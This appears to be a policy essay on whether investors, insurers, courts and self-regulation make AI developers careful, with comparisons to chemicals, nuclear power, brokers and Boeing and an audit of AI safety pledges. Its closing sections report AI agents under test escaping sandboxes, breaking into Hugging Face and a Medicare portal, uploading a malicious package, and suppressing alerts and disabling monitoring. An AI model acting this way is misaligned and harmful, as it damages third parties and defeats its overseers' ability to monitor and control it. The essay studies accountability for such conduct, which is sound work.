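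Larger studies of other kinds of misconduct find much smaller losses. *Market Perceptions of ESG Reputational Risk in the US Pharmaceutical Industry* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,720 damaging events at 116 drug companies. Environmental incidents lowered share prices, but social and governance incidents had no significant effect. More serious events did not produce larger losses, and big companies suffered less than small ones. The paper also cites a study by Capelle-Blancard and Petit, which covered about 33,000 news items from many industries and found that bad news cost a company around 0.1% of its value.

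A developer's decision to take precautions could depend on whether a failure would lower its value by 0.1% or by 21%. Anthropic's investors valued it at $380 billion in early 2026, so the smaller fall would cost them $380 million and the larger one about $80 billion. In the invented example at the start, a month of testing cost $50 million in sales and cut the probability of a bad failure by one percentage point. That month would save shareholders an expected $3.8 million if the fall were 0.1% and about $800 million if it were 21%, so the testing would be worth the lost sales only in the second case.

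For ordinary bad publicity, 0.1% is the safer guess because it is based on thousands of events. We can't infer much from it about a catastrophe, which investors would surely take more seriously than a typical news item.

Event studies also work poorly when other news arrives in the same week. Kharazian notes that investors marked down SpaceXAI after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, because of Musk's ties to the Trump administration. If one of its models had caused an accident that week, no one could have said with confidence how much of the fall was due to the accident.

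### What an insurer could do

Insurance covers part of a developer's losses, which by itself makes the developer less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can leave the first part of every loss with the customer, charge careful customers less, inspect their work, refuse to cover those that ignore a safety code, and deny claims from those that broke the policy's terms. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But others have cut prices to win business, or helped customers avoid liability through superficial compliance.

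Premiums can reward a precaution only to the extent that the policy covers the loss. If a precaution lowers the chance of a claim by *q* and the policy pays at most *C*, the insurer saves at most *q* × *C* on average and can't profitably offer a larger discount. In the earlier example, a $300 million precaution cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. Under a policy that pays up to $1 billion, the discount is at most $10 million. The policy would have to cover $30 billion before the discount alone paid for the precaution.

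An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. It avoids moral hazard because the developer keeps the risk, but it also leaves the insurer with no reason to inspect the developer.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers can add the least where customers already punish bad products, as with the assistant that deletes files. They could help most with catastrophes that injure third parties, but insurance policies typically exclude these risks. According to the paper, the market is unlikely to fill that gap on its own.

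It therefore proposes a law requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophe, preferably through a single specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want the insurer to inspect the others properly. A single insurer also couldn't lose customers to a more lenient rival. The law would forbid a developer to rely on an insurer that it owned alone, since the developer would then only be moving money between its own accounts. A broader requirement covering routine risks would do less good, because markets and courts already handle those risks best.

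Insurers would find it hard to set the premium because none has a history of claims from AI catastrophes. The paper bases its case for what insurance might achieve on how insurers have handled other extreme risks, including nuclear accidents and terrorism. It isn't evidence that insurers restrain AI developers today. The author, Cristian Trout, also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but could benefit if more developers had to buy insurance.

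### Lawsuits and changes to products

Courts and regulators have a clearer record of changing products than investors or insurers do. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute several such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, rather than to disclosure to investors. In November 2021, Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook, eight months after a court approved its $650 million settlement of an Illinois privacy case. Cruise, a driverless-car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI.

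We can't tell from these examples how often legal pressure works, because nobody has counted the lawsuits that changed nothing. The timing doesn't prove that legal costs made Meta drop its feature, which had also become unpopular with regulators. The Illinois lawsuit could succeed because the people whose faces Facebook had scanned could be identified and the law gave them a claim. A hospital that suspects a criminal used AI against it may have trouble showing that it was a victim and that it has a legal claim.

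A regulator can impose a fine without waiting for a victim who can prove a loss. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for practices it bans. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was on course for $25 billion in revenue that year, which would put its maximum fine at $1.75 billion. That is more than four times what a 0.1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost its shareholders. But most of the harms discussed so far do not come from banned practices, and companies will give even a large fine little weight if they don't expect the regulator to impose it.

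In 2026, US state attorneys general sued OpenAI. State suits could address harms that private claims miss, because a state can act for many residents whose individual losses are too small to justify going to court. The suits could also lead a developer to improve its products before any judgment, if it wants a better settlement or fears what a trial would reveal. It would be hard to attribute such improvements to the suits alone, because customers, journalists and lawmakers are also pressing OpenAI over the same products.

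## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power, finance and aviation

AI companies have had safety frameworks for only about three years, too short a time to show whether the frameworks reduce harm. Chemical makers, nuclear operators, stockbrokers and aircraft manufacturers have regulated themselves for decades. In the chemical industry, researchers can compare companies that joined a self-regulation scheme with companies that stayed out.

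### Responsible Care and pollution

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to follow these practices but did not set targets for the results. The pollution code demanded an "ongoing reduction" in waste without saying how large, and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet it by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and at the time of the study the association had never expelled one for noncompliance.

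To find out whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used the US government's inventory of toxic releases, which gave them figures for 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally release, and scored every plant on the difference:

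relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. This avoided penalising a company for being large or for selling a product that is dirty to make.

Large companies, well-known companies and those that mostly made chemicals were more likely to join, probably because the industry's bad reputation hurt them most. Companies whose plants polluted more than similar plants elsewhere were also more likely to join. These companies could learn the most from other members, but they could also cite their membership to a court or a journalist after an accident.

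The relative emissions of members of the programme improved more slowly than those of non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.4. The difference is no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compare each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left in those years, so that test had little data to draw on. In absolute terms, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, and members' only about 2 points faster. Because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even though companies outside the programme were doing at least as well.

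This comparison would be biased if companies joined the programme because they expected to find pollution hard to cut. To avoid this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less because it already has to do some of the work, but its plant in Louisiana has no new reason to pollute less. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes after the company joins, the programme is the likelier cause.

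Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The size of the effect is doubtful, because an earlier version, the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution per employee and found an increase of 7% to 9% in only some of its tests. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

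### The same companies had fewer accidents

The results for accidents are better. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 at other plants, but members' plants were also more hazardous. After adjusting for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a fall of 69%.

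I would not put much weight on the 69%.

The estimated reduction is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it implies that without the programme member plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100, nearly four times the actual rate among non-members. Matching member plants with similar non-member plants gives a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by who bears the losses. A serious accident destroys the company's own equipment, raises its insurance costs and exposes it to lawsuits. Much of the prevention is cheap because it consists of attention from managers, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution often takes expensive new equipment, and since the law left several of the chemicals unregulated, a company didn't necessarily save money by releasing less. Responsible Care seems to have helped companies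 do what was already in their financial interest, without much change in how they treated the people downwind. An AI developer has a similar reason to fix an assistant that deletes customers' files before it addresses harm to a hospital that isn't a customer.

### What certification added

From 2005, the association required members to be certified by outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

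One likely reason is that auditors check a company against the rules it has accepted. If those rules require a pollution programme but set no limit on pollution, a company can pass without polluting less. Members also hire their own auditors, an arrangement that made reports too lenient in an experiment with factories in India. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still presents certification as a strength. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 facilities that undergo outside audits and reports a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without the same figure for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that fall Responsible Care caused.

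### Protecting a shared reputation

Responsible Care did more for the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King measured how one company's accident affected other companies' share prices, using 735 companies and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. After Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible.

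Other things changed around 1990 too, but two results support the link to the programme. The loss did not simply fade with time after Bhopal, and the improvement appeared when accidents happened at members' plants, with members and non-members alike losing less. Barnett and King think plant tours and quick, open communication reassured people, although they did not measure the outreach directly.

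*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which followed chemical companies for ten years, found evidence that they took part in self-regulation to maintain an institution that benefited the whole industry. They did so even though outsiders gained as much as members, which gave each company a reason to free-ride. Companies can evidently cooperate to protect a shared reputation even when the law doesn't require it.

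This is less reassuring for the public, because a company that is no longer harmed by a rival's accident loses a strong reason to make its rivals operate safely. An association can also protect its members by improving their public image, and the pollution studies suggest that Responsible Care did this without making members cleaner than their competitors.

### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its founding chairman explained the motive to the political scientist Joseph Rees: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King). A second accident anywhere could have turned the public and the regulator against every plant in the country.

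Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends about two weeks at a plant. It watches people work, compares what it sees with the institute's standards and grades the plant. The report is confidential, so staff can speak fairly freely, but the chief executives of all the operators learn the grades at a private annual meeting. A poor grade embarrasses an executive in front of the peers whose opinion matters most to them.

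Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants, requires them to belong to the institute and considers its grades when setting premiums. Like the mutual that Trout proposes for AI developers, this arrangement gives each operator a stake in strict inspections of the others.

Peer pressure was not always enough. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a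 shutdown in one case.

Rees credits the institute with a large improvement in safety, but every operator joined, so he could not compare members with non-members. Government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. The system has also missed serious dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's lid, which neither the institute nor the commission had noticed for years.

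About half of US reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power competitively. In a 2014 study, the economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not deteriorate after the change and improved on some measures. Her finding weakens the objection that nuclear power is irrelevant to AI because, as King and Lenox note, price regulation sheltered the operators from competition. A reactor earns money only while it runs, so many of the failures that endanger the public also reduce the owner's sales. By the time of the change, the institute and the commission had been at work for about two decades. Competition can evidently coexist with careful operation when unsafe plants lose revenue and an outside body can close them.

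### When a promise to self-police changes conduct

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. A facility that accepted the offer was in effect promising to police itself. Short and Toffel examined which of these facilities then complied better with the law.

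Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to self-regulate when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of compliance. A company that makes a promise to escape a penalty has got what it wanted once the penalty is gone, but regular inspections give it a lasting reason to keep its systems working.

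The study is observational, so companies that already meant to improve may account for some of the difference. Still, the finding about poor compliers gives little reason to expect a voluntary scheme to reform the worst companies. It also suggests that inspecting a careful company's rivals helps that company stay careful, because it then loses less business by following the rules.

### Stockbrokers under a public supervisor

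American stockbrokers work under co-regulation. The law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules of conduct, examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion therefore usually ends a firm's brokerage business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties.

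Even these powers did not prevent a large failure in the 1990s. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, which was the dealers' profit, at a quarter of a dollar or more. FINRA's predecessor both owned and policed the Nasdaq market, and the dealers were among its most influential members. In 1996 the commission censured FINRA's predecessor, which had failed to enforce its rules and which agreed to separate regulation from running the market and to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

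Two academics could expose the practice because the prices were public. Records of individual brokers' misconduct are public too, but market participants make limited use of them. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about half of American financial advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs, and 44% of those find another job in the industry within a year.

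A private body that controls access to a market can also hurt outsiders. *The failure of private regulation* (Yue et al., 2013) describes how elite banks came to control the clearing house that Manhattan's banks had set up to regulate themselves. During panics, the elite banks kept non-members from getting emergency loans on equal terms, and the resulting failures spread to members. A body run by the largest AI developers might similarly write rules that suited them and burdened smaller competitors.

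### Boeing's delegated safety approval

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do part of its certification work, because the manufacturers have far more engineers. Boeing selected and employed the people who acted on the FAA's behalf while it was developing the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

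The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) describes strong commercial pressure on the 737 MAX project. Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model, and it had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if pilots needed simulator training before flying it. Boeing therefore had a direct financial reason to present the MCAS software as a minor change, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

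In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had not clearly explained how the design had changed. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff, while around 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work delegated by the FAA. The FAA could still legally refuse approval, but it lacked the information it needed to use that power.

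Market incentives did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Airlines are expert buyers with strong reasons to avoid crashes, yet they asked for less pilot training and could not see the risk that came with it. The crashes eventually cost Boeing around $20 billion. A loss that large should deter almost any company, but only if its decision-makers believe that a failure is likely.

### Are these cases typical?

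The nuclear institute and Boeing's delegation may be unrepresentative cases, because the institute is well known for having lasted and the delegation for two crashes. Schemes that failed quietly have disappeared, and those that work quietly attract no official inquiry. Delegation also covers many approvals that never lead to an accident, and US airlines went almost sixteen years after February 2009 without a major fatal crash. The MAX inquiries therefore can't be used to estimate how often delegation fails, but they do show how it failed in this case, because investigators had access to internal messages and test records that researchers rarely see.

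The objection is weaker for the chemical studies and for Short and Toffel, which cover hundreds or thousands of facilities that nobody picked for their results. But chemicals are not a typical industry. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves. Many people see AI the same way, so chemicals are a better comparison for AI than a random industry would be.

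The most reliable finding is the fairly narrow one that a code without penalties did not reduce pollution that cost its members little. The nuclear case shows that stricter self-regulation is possible, but not how often an industry could repeat it.

### Four conditions, applied to AI

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King attributes the success of self-regulation to outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum where members can revise the rules. AI developers need little help revising their rules, but the cases above suggest four conditions that are harder to meet.

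| Case | Shared fate | Visible performance | Power to exclude | Credible public threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Strong after Bhopal | Good for emissions | Never used | Weak for unregulated chemicals |
| Nuclear operators | Very strong | Good for peers, insurer and regulator | Strong, through insurance | Strong |
| Stockbrokers | Moderate | Good for prices and misconduct records | Strong | Strong, but slow in the 1990s |
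| Boeing and the 737 MAX | Weak | Poor | Rested with the regulator | Weak in practice |

AI developers share a common fate only in part, because one company's scandal can benefit another. When OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon angered users in early 2026, downloads of Claude, a competing product, rose. Nuclear operators mostly had local monopolies and could not take each other's customers. A disaster on the scale of Bhopal might give AI developers a similar shared fate, but the chemical and nuclear schemes both came after the disasters that prompted them.

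Safety performance is harder for outsiders to judge in AI than in the chemical industry. Anyone can look up the chemical releases that an American plant reports. Databases of AI incidents exist, but AI companies submit very few of the reports in them. Outsiders also have no agreed measure of how safe a developer's unreleased models are. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and this is currently true of AI.

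A developer can stay out of the Frontier Model Forum and still sell the same models to the same customers, so exclusion is a weak penalty. Competition law also limits how far rivals may go in punishing one another, which is one reason the chemical association was so lenient with its members. Proposals for an AI body on the brokers' model would make exclusion a stronger penalty by making membership a legal requirement. Insurers or cloud providers could have a similar effect by refusing to deal with non-members, though several large cloud providers develop AI models themselves and would be judging their competitors.

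The threat of government action is more credible in some places, and for some types of harm, than in others. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about twenty minutes of the revenue OpenAI expected for 2026. The EU can impose far larger fines. But the size of the penalty matters less if the regulator can't tell when a company has broken the rules. A public authority that depends on developers to explain what their models can do is in much the same position as the FAA was when it relied on Boeing to explain MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX.

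## How far AI companies keep their public pledges

AI developers report nothing comparable to the emissions data that chemical plants report, so most studies of their pledges score what the companies publish about themselves. Better evidence of how the companies and their models behave began to appear in 2026, much of it from accidents.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward people who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do. The White House didn't set up a system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

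Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers scored every company separately. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers, which is a lot for yes-or-no questions, and the whole team settled the disagreements. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on vague pledges, such as a general commitment to "protecting children".

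The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share risk information with other companies | 9 |
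| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for every danger listed in the pledge | 2 |
| Share non-public risk information with the government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies were most open about information that helps sell their products. All 16 described their models' abilities, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. Only five reported safety evaluations.

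Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. Companies earned some of the points for sharing information just by being members, so this gap doesn't show that the forum improved their conduct. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the companies that signed in September. But those seven were the forum's six members plus Inflection, which scored only 37%, so early signing doesn't explain much either.

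### What a zero means

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These figures count Palantir as a zero, but a more detailed table in the same paper gives it full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave 10 companies at zero.

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight pledges required companies to publish anything, and a company with good defences against theft has a sensible reason not to describe them. If two companies each let only 20 employees handle the weights, but only one says so on its website, the other gets zero. Some zeros went to companies that mostly don't develop models and have few weights to steal.

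Some points were too easy to earn. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Even perfect scores wouldn't show that the pledges changed companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the pledges better. Measuring the pledges' effect would require scoring companies before and after they signed, and scoring companies that never signed over the same period. The studies of Responsible Care in the chemical industry made this kind of comparison, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once.

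### The Seoul promises and later scorecards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Nine of them had also signed the White House pledges. Two years later, some had not published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged two of the Seoul signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (called Zhipu when it signed), to publish a full one.

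xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its framework six months after its own deadline, Gallagher reports. It included a rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Either the limit made xAI improve the model's honesty or xAI tuned the model to pass the test, and the score alone can't tell us which.

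Most frameworks contain few rules this specific. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

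| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, four did worse and one did better. The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

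These grades are expert opinions, and the institute that commissioned them campaigns on AI risk. Only seven experts gave grades, and each chose their own weights, so a drop from C+ to C could easily be noise. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is more believable.

The institute publishes the index partly to put reputational pressure on companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the December edition. This is some evidence that companies notice the index, though answering a survey is much easier than changing how a company releases models.

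The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by Stanford-led academics, scores developers on 100 indicators of how openly they describe how their models are built, what they can do and how they are used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had added new questions and several secretive companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer disclosed less. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Members of the Frontier Model Forum finished in the middle, and the researchers suggest that they disclose enough to avoid embarrassment but have little to gain by leading. IBM had scored only 53% on the White House pledges, so a company's openness about its models is not a reliable guide to how many of its promises it can document.

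### How California made safety frameworks binding

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, gave some of these promises legal force in January 2026. It requires AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to cover catastrophic risks in their safety frameworks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

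If a company breaks its own published framework, or misleads the public about whether it complies, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty based on the severity of the violation. Nobody else can sue for these penalties, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. The company may still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

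The law is therefore only as strict as the promises each company chooses to make. A developer that promises to test its models every month breaks the law if it skips a month, but one that promises to test "where appropriate" can hardly break it. This gives a company's lawyers good reason to recommend vague wording. Gallagher reports that Anthropic satisfied the law with a separate framework, much less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it left voluntary.

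Lawmakers also softened the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. Another amendment let companies send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models instead of making the assessments public. This mattered because the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were testing internally.

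OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, then asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first alleged breach came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes this as a precaution taken without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It also says OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards".

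The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, alleged that some of those safeguards were missing. The framework requires protections against misalignment, meaning behaviour such as deceiving the people in charge, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. OpenAI argued that it needed these protections only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy.

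The critics seem to have the better case on the framework's wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the policy, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI published its narrower reading in the safety report for the model it was releasing. As the Midas Project pointed out, OpenAI could have clarified the rule beforehand if it needed clarifying. But breaking the framework would not by itself make the model dangerous, and OpenAI could be right that the model needed no extra safeguards.

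No court has settled the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state has announced no penalty over the release. The good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statement that it complied with the law, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.

In September the Midas Project made a further allegation that is easier to check. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to place every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

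OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objects that the framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but if so, outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

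### Break-ins by models under test

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

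Two critics told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. If they were right, it reached that level at least six weeks before OpenAI announced Astra as its first Critical model.

California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks and broke its own internal policies. It adds that OpenAI claims to have discovered the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

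The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have known of at most about a third of the incidents.

One victim was the Australian government. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It is unclear from these dates whether OpenAI noticed the breach late or delayed telling anyone. Either way, for about three months the government could not check what the agent had seen or fix the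 weakness it had used. Medicare, like the hospital in the earlier example, could not punish the developer by taking its business elsewhere.

Anthropic's agents also broke into outside systems during tests (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company says it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

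Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents, or made it riskier to stay silent about them. Either effect would be a useful form of competitive pressure, but the timing could also be a coincidence.

Four incidents at Anthropic and 27 at OpenAI don't show that Anthropic is safer. A company that runs more tests will have more incidents, and one that monitors its agents closely will discover more of them. Some agents also interfere with monitoring. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

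Disclosure has brought OpenAI legal trouble. After it announced the Hugging Face attack, California opened an investigation, served the subpoena described in the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and used OpenAI's admissions against it in court. A rival might respond by being more careful or by avoiding looking too closely for its own incidents. One remedy is to reduce penalties for companies that report themselves, as the Environmental Protection Agency did. A state could also punish concealment more severely than the incident itself, so that a company would always do better by reporting.

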